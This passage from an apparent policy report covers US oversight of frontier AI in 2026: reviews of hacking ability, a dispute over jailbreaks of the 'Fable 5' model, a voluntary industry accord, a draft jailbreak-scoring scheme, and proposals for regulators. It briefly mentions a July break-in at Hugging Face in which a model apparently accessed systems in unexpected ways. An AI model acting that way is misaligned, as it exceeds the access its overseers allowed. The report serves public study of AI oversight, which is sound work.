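The evidence so far suggests both explanations are partly right. Officials could have used OpenAI's wording and AISI's exercises to prepare a threshold for hacking ability. It is harder to set a standard for safeguards, which was the issue with Fable 5. Anthropic says that even the developers, who have far more specialists than the government, had not agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak.

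The episode provides very little evidence about other defects, because the order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model could do well in every part of the review and still encourage a lonely teenager's delusions. The case also does not support the conceptual reading, because everyone involved agreed before release that it would be bad for a model to help strangers break into computer networks. They disagreed about how much help was too much, and about whether to compare that help with having no model or with the models already on sale.

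### From reviews to promises

The government's public steps after September relied more on the companies. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is not legally enforceable. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document under which each company should have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee.

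A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 4 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to set out within a week or two all the laws that apply to AI developers. He warned that "535 legislators" might otherwise write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* in The Straits Times.

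CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines agreed on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring its models. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and a board committee should aim to meet to review compliance.

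The controls are meant partly to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the July break-in at Hugging Face fairly well, so the companies and officials made preventing this kind of failure a requirement within five months. But each company still has to decide what counts as unexpected, and the auditor checks the company against its own standards.

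### Who would define failure?

Industry leaders proposed more permanent arrangements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-funded standards body. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an agency modelled on aviation regulation, and OpenAI called for mandatory testing. The proposals differ in who would decide that a model had failed, and this is the difference that matters for the argument about defects.

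Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In an industry-funded body like this, in-house experts would write the standard. They would probably know more about the models than officials do, and could revise a test more quickly than Congress could amend a law. But the body would be as open to capture as Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

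Such a body might produce something like the draft system for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic is working on with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic says the draft would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it mainly involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine the scores and what total justifies a recall. Amazon and Anthropic would both help make that decision, even though Amazon had reported the jailbreak and Anthropic had sold the model.

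Under Amodei's proposal, public officials would define failure within limits set by Congress. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day of the suspension, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent process based on technical facts. An aircraft maker can read the safety standards before it builds a plane, and an AI agency could offer developers the same certainty. But the agency would have far less experience than an aviation regulator with decades of crash investigations, and it would need the specialists whom Ball says the government lacks.

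Mandatory testing does not by itself define a defect, because someone must still decide which results count as failures. If the developer decides, the public may learn no more than it did about GPT-6.1 Astra. Letting officials decide would be approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Testing alone would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, since the government had tested the model's safeguards before release.

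Making these proposals binding would probably require a new law. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, none of which had passed by late November. Democrats won large majorities in that month's elections, but the president opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin supports strong legislation and thinks it could get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By his count, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it.
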